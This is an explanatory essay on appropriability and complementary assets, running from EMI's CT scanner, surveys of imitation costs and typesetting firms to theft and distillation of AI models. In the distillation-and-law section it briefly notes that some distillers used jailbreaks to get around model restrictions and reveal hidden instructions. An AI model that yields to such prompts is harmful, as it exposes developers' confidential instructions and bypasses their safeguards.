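# Appropriability and complementary assets: who profits from an innovation, and when a thief can

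## Why inventors can lose to those who copy them

Appropriability is the degree to which the firm that develops a new technology can keep the profits from it. Those profits often go instead to imitators, customers, or firms that own what economists call complementary assets, which are other things the technology needs, such as factories, a sales force or repair shops. David Teece joined the two ideas in a 1986 paper, "Profiting from Technological Innovation". By 1999 it was the most cited paper ever published in *Research Policy*, according to Teece's own list of *Publications*.

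### EMI and the CT scanner

The standard example is the computed tomography (CT) scanner, which X-rays the body from many angles and uses a computer to combine the readings into a picture of a single slice. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, invented it. EMI was best known for its records and, as Prospect's *Scanner in the works* (2004) points out, had no experience in the medical equipment business. It launched the scanner in the United States in 1973. According to Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the 1986 paper, EMI lost the market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in October 1979, the same year another British company, Thorn, took over the ailing EMI. General Electric (GE) later bought the scanner business from Thorn.

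The decline was less smooth than this summary suggests. *Playing leap-frog with Elephants* (Mitchell, 1991), a business case based on public sources and interviews with people at EMI and its competitors, gives American market shares by year. EMI had the whole market in 1973, 98% in 1974, 71% in 1975 and 37% in 1976, when Technicare, an American maker of nuclear imaging equipment, took first place with 46%. EMI regained the lead in 1977 with 41%, then lost it again in 1978. Over the same years, American sales of CT scanners grew from $7 million to $360 million, so EMI was selling far more than it had as a monopolist, and a manager looking only at sales would have seen little wrong.

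EMI lost its position partly because rivals could reverse engineer the scanner, working out its design from the finished product once it was on the market. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel (2008), in *Appropriating the Returns from Innovation*, explain that the scanner combined well-known X-ray, computing and imaging technologies in a new way, so once the idea of combining them was public there was little left to hide. Patents helped only a little. Mitchell reports that most competitors ignored EMI's patents, hoping that courts would strike them down or that EMI would settle. Courts later upheld some of the claims, and royalties kept coming in, but by then EMI had lost its position. The scanner's software also exposed the mathematics that turned X-ray readings into images. EMI's British managers refused to share the mathematics with their own American engineers, but one of the engineers worked it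 out from the software late in 1976, according to JIRA's *Development of the EMI 7070 and Beyond*, an account published by a Japanese imaging industry association.

"Reverse engineered" is too simple a description of what GE did. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel say that GE bought one of EMI's first scanners and designed around the patents. Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, says that GE decided in 1972 not to duplicate EMI's system. Its engineers replaced EMI's thin pencil of X-rays with a broad fan, which cut the time for a scan from more than two minutes to less than ten seconds. Hounsfield had considered the fan beam and rejected it. GE learned from EMI mainly that such a machine worked and that hospitals would pay for it. This is consistent with Teece's account, in which followers need not be imitators in the narrow sense.

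The rest of the explanation is that hospitals needed training, support and quick repairs as well as the scanner, because it was far more sophisticated than their ordinary equipment. Mitchell adds that manufacturers generally had to sell and service advanced equipment through their own staff, with a separate network for each medical specialty, and that service contracts often earned more than the sale itself. At the end of 1974 EMI had five people in American sales and service. GE had the largest direct sales network in American radiology, and some hospitals bought almost everything from it. That year GE made 22.5% of the world's sales of diagnostic imaging equipment and EMI 3.8%, according to *The Diagnostic Imaging Equipment Industry* (Tilly and Handel, 1998). Tilly and Handel also found that, across the industry, academics and small companies typically developed the new kinds of machine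 and the largest companies followed quickly, using their engineers and their marketing and service networks.

EMI had other troubles, and any of them might have been enough to make it fail. From 1977 American regulators required hospitals to get approval for expensive purchases, which shrank the market. EMI's factories were more than a year behind on orders. Its engineers in London and Chicago fought over rival designs, and its music division was doing badly. So we cannot tell from EMI alone how much its lack of a sales and service network mattered.

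The other firms in the scanner market are better evidence. Syntex, a drug company, and Varian, an electronics manufacturer, both licensed advanced scanner designs from Stanford University but could do little with them. Syntex never held more than 4% of the American market and soon withdrew. Varian's scanner had technical faults, the company was unknown to buyers of such equipment, and its share reached only 2%. When Varian gave up, GE acquired the rights to the Stanford patents and added them to its own work.

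Technicare led the market in 1976 because it had a better scanner, even though its existing customers were in nuclear medicine rather than radiology, where most CT sales were by then taking place. A superior product can apparently win for a year or two without the ideal network. But EMI's last model, the 7070, suggests that a better product is not always enough. It rotated in three seconds and had the finest resolution available, and EMI booked more than 80 orders within a year. GE's competing model was slower and less accurate, but GE could offer heavy discounts and already supplied many of the hospitals with X-ray equipment. EMI, short of money after a nine-month delay, could not afford to match those discounts. This is JIRA's account, supplied by John F. Moore and a company that former EMI engineers set up, so it may flatter the machine. Still, when the new owners tried to cancel the orders,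 most of the hospitals insisted on delivery.

### Teece's question

Teece asks why the first firm to bring an innovation to market often fails to profit from it, and who profits instead. He sorts the outcomes in a grid by whether the firm is the innovator (the first to develop the technology) or a follower, and whether it wins or loses. The first three examples below are his, and the fourth comes from the scanner market.

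| | Wins | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Innovator** | Universal Oil Products, a research firm that developed refining processes for the oil industry | Royal Crown, first to sell a diet cola, which Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once |
| **Follower** | IBM, whose 1981 personal computer used standard parts and an ordinary design | Syntex, which licensed a CT scanner design and soon left the market |

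Most of Teece's analysis concerns innovators who lose to followers. His first main variable is how hard the technology is to copy, which he calls the appropriability regime. The regime is "tight" if copying is hard and "weak" or "loose" if it is easy. His second is who controls the complementary assets, and whether those assets are ordinary ones that anyone can rent or special ones that few firms hold.

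### The thief as an imitator

The firms that followed EMI obtained their knowledge openly. Some licensed designs from universities, and others hired engineers or bought a machine and studied it. According to Siemens Healthineers' own *History of CT*, the head of Siemens' X-ray development visited EMI's laboratory in London in 1972, where Hounsfield explained the invention over lunch. Siemens began developing a scanner the same year. Some of these companies may have infringed EMI's patents by selling their machines, but patents are public documents, and it is legal to read them.

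A thief is an imitator who obtained the knowledge unlawfully, for instance by breaking into a computer network or bribing an employee. In Teece's terms, a successful theft overcomes the innovator's protection of the technology but does not provide the complementary assets needed to profit from it. Someone who had stolen a complete set of scanner drawings in 1975 would have been in roughly the position of Syntex or Varian, with a design but no service engineers and no standing with radiologists, and would also have lacked their legal right to use the design.

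The question matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because so much of an AI system's value is in a computer file. The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical formula whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called its weights. To train the model, developers give it a passage of text, have it predict what comes next, measure the error, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text, then train the model further on particular tasks. A finished model may have a trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable hard drive.

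Running a trained model is called inference. The computer loads the weights, takes in the user's question, and calculates the answer one fragment of a word at a time. Each fragment takes a great deal of arithmetic, so a company with many users needs many machines for as long as it offers the service. This processing capacity is called compute, which in practice means specialised chips and the buildings and electricity that keep them running. Training needs compute too, usually in one large effort. Anyone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference.

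There are two ways to get much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. One is distillation, in which a developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model, records the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones, so that it picks up some of the strong model's abilities. The strong model's owner may permit or forbid this. The other way is to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to take. A thief who wants to sell a stolen model has to compete with everyone who runs a free one.

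### What counts as profit

Profit is what remains after a firm has paid for all its inputs at market price, so sales alone are a poor guide to it. EMI's scanner business still had customers when it closed, but according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, EMI withdrew in 1980 because competition had made the business unprofitable.

Suppose a thief steals a model's weights and sells access to the model for $10 million a year. Renting the chips to run it costs $7 million, and staff, electricity and finding customers cost another $2 million, which leaves a profit of $1 million. The profit from the theft is the same if the thief already owns the chips, because the thief could have rented them out for $7 million without stealing anything. That part of the income is a return on owning chips, and leaving it out of the costs would make theft look profitable for anybody with a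 large enough data centre.

The thief pays nothing for the research and training that produced the model. This saving helps less in a price war than it seems to, because the innovator has already spent that money and does better to keep selling at any price that covers its running costs than to stop. A thief with higher running costs can therefore lose the price war. The thief's profit also depends on the prices of its inputs. If chips become scarce and the rent in the example rises from $7 million to $8 million, the thief's profit falls to zero and the extra $1 million goes to the owner of the chips.

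## How hard a technology is to copy

A thief avoids the cost of research, but a lawful imitator often avoids much of it as well. How much the imitator saves depends on the appropriability regime, meaning the conditions outside the firm, other than market structure, that govern whether an innovator can keep the profits from an innovation. Teece divides it into two main parts, the legal protection available to the innovator and the nature of the technology.

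### Legal protection and the nature of the technology

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing how it works. Copyright covers a particular piece of writing or program code but leaves others free to use the ideas in it. Trade secret law applies to people who obtain or disclose valuable information improperly, if the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. It does not protect against a rival who discovers the secret independently or works it out from a product bought in a shop.

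Teece thinks patents work well for new chemicals and rather simple mechanical inventions. For other inventions, rivals can often invent around a patent at modest cost. Trade secrets are an alternative only if the firm can sell its product while keeping the underlying technology hidden.

How hard a technology is to copy depends partly on whether it is a product or a process. Competitors can buy a product and take it apart, but a firm can keep a process inside its factory. Ease of copying also depends on how much of the knowledge people can write down. Codified knowledge, such as a blueprint or a computer program, is easy to send and receive. Teece points out that this makes it more exposed to industrial espionage than tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on unless someone who has it demonstrates it.

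Teece's example of a tight regime is the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. His example of a loose one is the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best plan when resources are limited, such as the most profitable mix of products for a factory with a fixed number of machine hours. Anyone who reads a description of the algorithm can use it, but drinking Coca-Cola doesn't reveal the formula. The formula is as easy to write down as the algorithm, though, and a single leaked copy could end its secrecy, so a tight regime can depend on knowledge that is easy to steal.

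Some technologies stay hard to copy even when a rival has a sample. Most petrochemical processes depend on a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction. An innovator that licenses such a process can make licensees promise not to analyse the catalyst. According to Teece, a licensee that broke the promise would gain little, because the catalyst's most important properties come from its physical structure, and analysing the structure does not reveal how to produce it. The licensee has to keep buying from the innovator, who can cut off the supply and perhaps force the plant to close. A thief who stole a drum of catalyst would likewise not know how to make more when it ran out.

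### What copying costs

The economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, tried to measure the cost of imitation directly in a 1981 study, which Mansfield (1984) summarises in *R&D and Innovation*. They obtained data from firms on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They counted everything the imitator spent, from applied research and prototypes to factory equipment and the start of marketing, including the cost of inventing around any patent. On average, a lawful imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long.

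Patents usually raised the cost of imitation only modestly. Among 33 of the products, the increase was less than 20% in 23 cases, though the cost at least doubled in six. Rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years.

A rival that stole the design of one of these products would have avoided much of the research but still needed the factory equipment and the marketing.

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reached broadly similar results with a much larger sample. This study, known as the Yale survey, covered 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. They estimated the cost of duplicating a competitor's innovation well enough to affect the market significantly, as a share of the competitor's spending on research and development (R&D). For a major new product, the median industry's estimate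 was 51% to 75% without a patent and 76% to 100% with one. The median estimate of the time needed was one to three years in either case.

The effect of a patent varied greatly by industry. It added about 40 percentage points to the cost of imitating a new drug, but only 7 to 15 points for major electronic products. Levin and colleagues think this is most likely because a court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical, but has much more difficulty deciding whether parts of two complicated machines do the same work in the same way. Complexity can also protect a product without a patent. Guided missiles, for example, were very expensive to duplicate whether or not they were patented.

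The managers also thought that only three to five firms in the median industry could duplicate a major innovation. The cost estimates therefore describe what a competent rival would pay, and an outsider with the same information might fail however much it spent.

Even when copying is cheap, it takes time, and the innovator can earn money during the delay. *The Logic of Appropriability* (Winter, 2006) gives the return on each unit of output as (*P* − *c*)Δ*t*, where *P* is the price, *c* is the cost of production and Δ*t* is the time before imitators arrive. Suppose a product cost $60 million to develop and earns $4 million a month above its production costs until competition removes the margin. A 24-month lead brings in $96 million, which leaves $36 million after the development cost. If a theft lets a rival arrive after 12 months instead, the innovator earns $48 million and falls $12 million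 short of the development cost, whether or not the thief makes any money.

### How firms rate their protections

Levin and colleagues also asked the managers how well various methods protected the advantage from an innovation, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The average scores were:

| Method | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
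| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Learning to produce more cheaply before rivals do | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Secrecy scored higher than patents for processes but lower for products, as one would expect if processes are easier to hide. Among the 18 industries with the most responses, the drug industry was the only one in which a majority rated product patents above every other method.

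These findings are managers' opinions, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. The sample also left out companies without publicly traded securities, so it contained few start-ups. A patent may be worth more to a start-up because it has no sales force to rely on.

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, tried a less subjective measure. In 1994, in what became known as the Carnegie Mellon survey, they asked American manufacturers' research laboratories what percentage of their innovations each method had effectively protected in the previous three years. They received 1,478 responses. For products, secrecy and lead time each scored just over 50%, and patents came last of the main methods. For processes, secrecy was clearly first. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not account for how much each innovation is worth. Patents might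 protect only a tenth of a firm's innovations, but that tenth could earn nearly all the money.

The rise of secrecy is the most surprising result. To compare the two surveys fairly, Cohen and colleagues looked only at large firms in 33 industries that both covered. In the Yale survey, secrecy was not among the top two methods of protecting products in any of these industries, but by 1994 it ranked in the top two in 24 of them. They could not explain the change, but they doubt that the wording of the questions caused it. Japanese firms that were asked the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the major methods and patents among the most effective. The regime for a technology may therefore differ between countries.

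In more recent surveys, companies also rank secrecy ahead of patents. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) uses US Census data from 2008 to 2015, which cover small companies and service industries as well as large manufacturers. Fewer than 2% of companies held patents, but those companies did over 90% of private R&D. About 95% of all companies said utility patents, which cover how an invention works, were not important to them, and companies consistently rated trade secrets higher.

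The 95% is so high because most companies have little technology to protect by any method. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Importance of intellectual property protection, by type*, a US government table for 2018, about 81% of companies also called trade secrets not at all important. Companies that do or fund R&D are a better guide. In 2022, 28% of them considered utility patents very important and about 45% said the same of trade secrets, according to the same agency's *Importance of types of intellectual property protections*.

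Theft can destroy a secret and shorten an innovator's lead, but it doesn't weaken a patent. A thief who sells the product where the patent applies still infringes it. Most innovators outside the drug industry rely more on secrecy and lead time than on patents, so theft threatens the protections they value most.

### Openness and computer security

The appropriability regime is different from openness, which is how much of a technology its developer lets others see. *Old Moats for New Models*, an essay on competition in AI by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, argues that openness and competition have historically had little to do with each other. Drug companies guard their discoveries with patents and secrecy, yet several often sell successful drugs of the same class. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin because of their brands and distribution, although the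 main patents expired more than two decades ago. Publishing a technology makes it easier to copy, but others may still fail to compete successfully with the firm that published it.

One firm's computer security is also different from the appropriability regime. If somebody took Coca-Cola's formula from an unprotected computer, Coca-Cola would lose its secret, but other companies' recipes would be just as hard to work out by tasting their drinks. The periodic table, by contrast, changed the regime for the whole chemical industry. According to *Secrecy and Patents*, a study of American trade secret law, it made reverse engineering easier, which weakened secrecy, but it also helped inventors codify and patent their chemical inventions.

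A firm's security affects how likely a theft is, while the protection that remains afterwards depends on the appropriability regime. For example, a court may enforce a patent against the thief, or the stolen files may leave out what only the engineers know.

### Do firms choose their own regime?

Teece treats the regime as something an innovator has to accept. A chapter in *The Handbook of Technology and Innovation Management* argues instead that firms can change it, at least to some degree. *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation* (Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, 2016) gives examples of firms strengthening and weakening their protection. Intel enforces its patents with aggressive lawsuits, and Apple is known for enforcing secrecy. Tesla announced in 2014 that other companies could use its patents in good faith, possibly in the hope that its technology would become the standard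 for electric cars. A firm may gain from weakening its protection if it owns something else that becomes more valuable as the technology spreads.

The objection is correct but incomplete, because law and technology still limit what a firm can choose. Intel's lawsuits would achieve nothing if courts did not enforce patents, and no company could make the simplex algorithm secret again. A firm can also loosen a regime much more easily than it can tighten one, since it can publish a secret at any time but can rarely undo the disclosure.

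Winter adds that an early-stage innovation is a set of possibilities, and the innovator has some choice about what to sell and what to keep. A company that invents a better catalyst could sell the catalyst, license the whole process or make the final chemical itself, and each choice would expose something different to rivals. An analyst therefore has to judge the regime separately for each part of a technology that a firm might expose.

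### The parts of an AI model

A model's weights are entirely codified, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. But customers never receive the weights when a company runs the model on its own machines and offers access over the internet. The company can sell a chatbot this way and keep the weights as easily hidden as a process, which meets Teece's condition for a workable trade secret. A company that publishes the weights or installs them on customers' machines gives up much of this protection.

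Like the catalyst, a model's weights do not reveal how they were made. Someone who steals them can run the model but cannot tell from them how the developer selected the training data or which experiments failed. Unlike a drum of catalyst, the weights are never used up, so the thief depends on the innovator only for the next version.

The code that trains and runs the model is codified too. Copyright can cover the code, but it does not stop a rival from writing a new program that does the same job. If the code is secret, trade secret law may also protect it.

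Training methods are partly public and partly tacit. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which most modern language models rest, and universities teach the statistics and computer science behind it. But Azoulay and colleagues argue that training a model also takes craft. Experienced researchers develop an intuition, much of it through trial and error, for how to prepare the data and choose the many settings that govern a training run. They compare this with early genetic engineering, where the science was public but newcomers needed long apprenticeships with the pioneers. Patents protect little of this knowledge, because much AI research may count as abstract ideas, which are not patentable, and because the field moves faster than patent offices do.

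The model's outputs are the easiest part to obtain, since the company sends them to every customer.

In 2024, Azoulay and colleagues guardedly concluded that the leading AI companies had a tight regime, due more to secrecy and tacit knowledge than to patents. The field was young, and they expected knowledge to spread as trained people became less scarce and moved between companies. They also doubted that secrecy or intellectual property would keep innovative newcomers out for long. This is compatible with a tight regime, because a particular model can be hard to copy even when it is possible to build one that is about as good. This also fits the Yale survey, in which managers on average rated independent research the most effective way to learn about a competitor's new technology, ahead of reverse engineering and hiring the competitor's staff.

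The developments of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern a model's outputs. The barriers that Azoulay and colleagues describe all protect the inside of a model, and distillation avoids them because it needs only the model's answers. By 2026 it was common practice. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a legal commentary (Sokhansanj, 2026), reports Elon Musk's court testimony that AI companies generally distil one another's models and that his own company, xAI, had done at least some of it. In February 2026, Anthropic complained that three Chinese developers had used thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation. Distillation does not give the copier the original weights or the developer's know-how, so the appropriability regime is still fairly tight for those, but it has become loose for the behaviour that customers can see. The 2024 verdict was therefore about right for a thief who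 wants the model itself, but too favourable to the innovator if an imitation of the model's behaviour is good enough.

### Distillation and the law

Sokhansanj argues that existing law mostly does not treat unauthorised distillation as theft, though many in the American debate call it that. Copyright does not help the original model's developer, because distillation copies no program code and American law recognises no copyright in text that an AI system wrote without enough human authorship. Patents are also a poor fit, since training on a model's answers does not by itself copy a patented method.

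Trade secret law looks more promising because AI companies keep their models secret, but it is hard to apply to distillation. Distillers normally collect only a model's answers, and a company that sells those answers to anyone with an account will find it hard to claim that it made reasonable efforts to keep them secret.

The best counter-argument is that a distiller with thousands of false accounts can learn far more than any ordinary customer. Some distillers have also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, which can reveal the developer's hidden instructions to the model. A federal appeals court accepted a somewhat similar argument in *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Anyone could look up a life insurance quote on the plaintiff's website, but the defendant had allegedly collected enough quotes in bulk to threaten the plaintiff's business, and the court allowed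 a trade secret claim. Sokhansanj thinks the case does not apply to distillation because it involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code.

The argument would be stronger if distillers had obtained information that ordinary users never see, such as a model's full private reasoning or the probability it gives each possible next word fragment. Sokhansanj knows of no evidence that they have. One recent lawsuit claimed that jailbreaking was trade secret theft, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits. Sokhansanj opposes new property rights in model outputs, and an AI company's lawyers would no doubt argue the case differently.

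Contracts can prevent some copying that trade secret law does not. An AI company's terms of service often forbid customers to use the outputs to train a competing model, so a customer who does it anyway breaks the contract even if the outputs are not a trade secret. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and someone who finds the same outputs on a public website may not have agreed to anything. The company must also find out who a customer is before suing them.

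The terms also give the company grounds to close an account, which can bring in a stronger law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking. Since the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the Act. The test is whether people entered a part of a system that was closed to them, regardless of why they used the open parts. A distiller who returns under a false identity after the company has shut it out may therefore face more legal risk. In *United States v. Cuomo*, another appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had used other people's credentials to take protected records from a public state website.

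As of July 2026, Congress was considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill aimed specifically at distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it in April. The bill would allow the government to impose sanctions, which are useful against companies based in China because they do not require a distiller to appear in an American court. Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better as a punishment or a tool of foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

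## What else an innovation needs: generic, specialised and cospecialised assets

An imitator that gets past the innovator's legal and technical protection still needs complementary assets to make the product, sell it and support customers. Teece sorts these assets into three kinds by whether the innovation and the asset depend on each other.

### Three kinds of dependence

A generic asset serves many purposes and does not have to be adapted to the innovation. Teece's example is a factory for running shoes, where most of the equipment is general-purpose and only the moulds for the soles have to fit a particular shoe.

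An asset is specialised when it depends on the innovation or the innovation depends on it, but the dependence is not mutual. A mould for a shoe's sole depends on the shoe, since it is scrap if the shoe doesn't sell, while the shoe company can always order another mould. Container shipping depended on trucks to carry the containers inland, but truck owners depended much less on containers, because they could convert their trucks to flatbeds at low cost.

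A cospecialised asset and the innovation it supports depend on each other. A container terminal is of little use without container ships, and the ships need somewhere to unload. Mazda's rotary engine, which has a spinning rotor instead of pistons, needed specialised repair shops. Those shops had little work without Mazda's cars, and few people would buy the cars if nobody could repair them.

Later writers use the terms differently. *Going Headless?* (2026), a paper on AI companies, calls an asset specialised only if the asset depends on the innovation, which leaves the trucks without a category. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel use "specialised" for both one-way and two-way dependence. The direction of dependence is still worth specifying because it shows who would suffer if the two sides stopped working together. A trucking company could leave container shipping more easily than a container line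 could do without trucks.

Dependence also makes an asset hard to obtain by contract. Somebody has to pay for it before anyone knows whether the innovation will sell, and loses the money if it doesn't. Apple had to commit to buying a certain number of copier parts before Canon would supply them for the LaserWriter, an early laser printer.

A practical test is whether a rival could hire the asset tomorrow at a market price. Anyone can place an order with a shoe factory or hire a truck. But a rival with a perfect copy of Mazda's engine would probably have struggled to find mechanics who could repair it, except at Mazda's own dealers.

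Trucks are specialised under Teece's definition, which is based on dependence, but generic under the test, because they are easy to hire. The test is closer to the definition in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005), which describes generic assets as commodities that firms can buy or rent on the open market. The test is better for judging whether an imitator can get started, while Teece's definition is better for working out who loses money if the product fails.

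How quickly a firm can get an asset also matters. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel give the example of Immunex, a biotechnology firm that launched the arthritis drug Enbrel in 1998 and was selling $750 million of it a year by 2001. Immunex had not built enough manufacturing capacity to meet the demand, and by 2002 Johnson & Johnson, a much larger company, had caught up with a drug of its own.

Rothaermel and Hill tested whether the kind of asset affects who does well. They followed four industries over 26 years, in each of which a new technology had made the established firms' technical skills obsolete. They expected those firms to do worse as a group if newcomers could sell the new technology using generic assets, and better if it needed specialised ones. The results broadly matched these predictions. The makers of electromechanical calculators illustrate the first case. Electronic calculators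 were reliable enough to need no servicing, and ordinary office equipment shops could sell them, so the old firms had nothing that the newcomers wanted. Four industries is a small sample. The study also combined specialised with cospecialised assets, so we can't tell from it whether the direction of dependence mattered.

### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an asset that the innovation needs and whose supply is fixed or tightly held, so its owner can demand a share of the profit. An asset can be essential without being a bottleneck. Suppose a gadget sells for $100 and costs $70 to make and ship, including $2 for a cardboard box. The maker can't ship the gadget without a box, so it would pay up to $32 for one. But dozens of firms make boxes, so competition keeps the price at $2. If one firm made every box in the country, it could charge far more.

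A generic asset can be a bottleneck when it is scarce. Teece quotes a participant in the American personal computer industry of the 1980s who complained that there were huge numbers of computer and software makers but not enough shelf space. Shelf space is generic because a shelf can hold any brand of computer, yet this person thought the industry's profit and power lay with distribution. Teece generally expects shortages of generic assets to be brief, because firms run little risk in adding equipment that has many uses. This expectation is reasonable for shoe machinery but less so for anything that takes years to build.

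Bottlenecks also shift from one asset to another. *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* (Teece, 2018) gives the example of a new generation of faster mobile networks, which may raise video providers' profits while the network operators pay for the new equipment. An imitator that has secured one scarce asset may later be held back by lacking another.

### Before and after a dominant design

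How much complementary assets matter depends on the age of the industry. At first, firms sell very different versions of a product and compete mainly on design. They produce small numbers with general-purpose equipment, because building a specialised factory is risky when the version it makes may disappear. Eventually the market may settle on a dominant design, such as the Model T Ford in cars or the Douglas DC-3 in aircraft. Firms then compete more on price, which favours firms with large factories, production experience and wide distribution, so specialised assets become decisive.

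An early innovator can easily choose the wrong design. De Havilland's Comet jet airliner entered service several years before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws. De Havilland had already committed to production and could not switch to the kind of aircraft Boeing made standard. A thief with the Comet's drawings would have faced the same flaws. Before a dominant design emerges, a thief needs few specialised assets to exploit a stolen design, but that design may soon be worthless. After it emerges, the thief can be surer of what the technology is worth but needs far more of these assets to compete.

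Teece says this sequence fits mass markets better than small ones. If customers want different things and making more units does not lower the cost per unit much, several designs can survive and general-purpose equipment remains good enough.

Azoulay and colleagues consider whether AI has a dominant design. The candidate is the transformer, which most language models use. Its early success suggests that developers will spend years improving it until they reach its limits. But many image generators use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture. Another alternative, the liquid neural network, may need less computing power and looks attractive for robots and self-driving vehicles. In 2024, Azoulay and colleagues took the conventional view that transformer-based models were in the rapid growth phase that many technologies go through before levelling off.

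There is a strong case that language models have a dominant design. Developers keep changing how they train these models, but innovation usually continues at a lower level after a dominant design emerges. Ford, for example, introduced its V-8 engine in the 1930s, long after the Model T. However, a dominant design should also shift competition from design to price, and AI companies still compete heavily on what their models can do.

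Teece expected complementary assets to matter little while firms were still competing on design, but AI developers need enormous amounts of compute just to find out whether a new design works. An imitator with little compute is therefore at a disadvantage even if the industry has not settled on a design. Commercial aircraft were similar. Teece notes that developing one cost more than a billion dollars, so a manufacturer could afford only variations on a basic design.

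### What protected the typesetting firms

The best historical evidence on how long complementary assets last comes from typesetting machines, which arrange text for printing. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) covers the industry from 1886 to 1990. In that time it moved from machines that cast type from hot metal to photographic machines, then to machines that formed letters on a cathode-ray tube, and finally to laser machines. Each change made much of the established firms' technical skill obsolete.

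Tripsas's interviews with managers and engineers, cited in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014), indicated that the established firms invested at least as much in the new technology as the newcomers did. The established firms' machines were nevertheless worse in every generation, but newcomers displaced these firms in only one of the three changes.

Tripsas attributes this to the established firms' specialised assets, some of which kept their value. Their factories lost value because each suited only one generation of machine. Their sales and service networks became less important once ordinary offices began to buy typesetting machines. Their font libraries kept their value longest because new machinery did not make the typefaces obsolete. In the Convergence interview *How Firms Adapt To Technology*, Tripsas says the libraries were difficult for other firms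 to replicate and gave their owners time to adapt. When Adobe created its desktop publishing system in the 1980s, it licensed fonts from Mergenthaler Linotype that dated back to the 1800s.

The claim that typeface libraries were "difficult to replicate" needs some qualification. According to The Lawlers' *Fonts were not always universal*, a blog about the printing trade, almost every manufacturer stole its competitors' typeface designs, altered them slightly if at all, and sold them under similar names. The libraries may still have protected their owners, because each maker's machines used proprietary fonts. A manufacturer that copied a typeface still had to produce it for its own machines, and repeat this many times to build a large library.

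PostScript, Adobe's language for describing a printed page, then freed fonts from being tied to particular machines. Typotheque's *New Faces* says that by 1988 anyone with the right desktop tools could make a typeface. Mergenthaler could still charge for its fonts, but they no longer gave customers the same reason to buy its machines.

The typesetting case also shows that an imitator can sometimes copy a complementary asset as well as the technology. Typeface designs were much easier to copy than a service network. AI training data is similarly vulnerable to copying because it is a set of files.

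Owning such assets can also lead a firm to choose a less promising technology. Wu and colleagues built a mathematical model in which an established firm may rationally make this choice because the technology makes better use of what the firm already has. NCR, which made cash registers, bought an early computer company in 1953. Its salespeople found binary arithmetic alarming, so NCR had the company design a machine that used decimal arithmetic. Kodak invented the first digital camera in 1975 but later put much of its effort into hybrids such as Photo CD, which relied on film and on the shops that developed it. Kodak filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012.

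Tripsas puts more weight on managers' beliefs. Polaroid's managers were convinced that the money was in selling prints, so they would not release a digital camera until it could produce a print. The cases don't show which explanation is right, because a manager protecting a valuable asset would often make the same decision as one clinging to an old belief. Under either explanation, a newcomer has an advantage because it owns nothing that the new technology would make worthless.

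### The assets an AI model needs

Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets for AI models, the first six in the table below. The table adds chips, which they count as part of the compute environment, and skilled people, whom they discuss mainly under appropriability, because both are important enough to consider separately. They do not sort the assets into Teece's three kinds, so the last column is a judgment, made with the trained model as the innovation.

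| Asset | What it includes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Compute environment | Hardware, networks and software for training models | Generic, but a bottleneck at large scale |
| Model serving | Machines and software that run the model for users, and its place in other products | Generic machines, specialised distribution |
| Safety and governance | Safeguards, testing, audits and oversight | Partly cospecialised |
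| Benchmarks and metrics | Standard tests of what a model can do | Mostly generic |
| Non-public data | Training material that is not freely available | Specialised |
| Data network effects | Users' feedback improves the model, which attracts more users | Cospecialised |
| Chip supply | The ability to buy new AI chips | Generic, but often a bottleneck |
| Engineering teams | People who can train, run and repair models | Generic skills, cospecialised knowledge |

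Compute is generic because the same chips can train or run any company's model, and cloud companies rent them out. It is less clearly generic at large scale. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced plans to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, and nobody could have rented a system of that size at a day's notice. Engineers must also match hardware and software carefully to train a large model, so a system they have tuned for one developer's models is partly specialised.

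Chip supply is a separate asset from compute, because a developer can rent compute only if somebody has been able to buy the chips. Chip shortages affect even the leading developers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress in 2023 that the company aimed to design systems that did not maximise user engagement, partly because chips were scarce.

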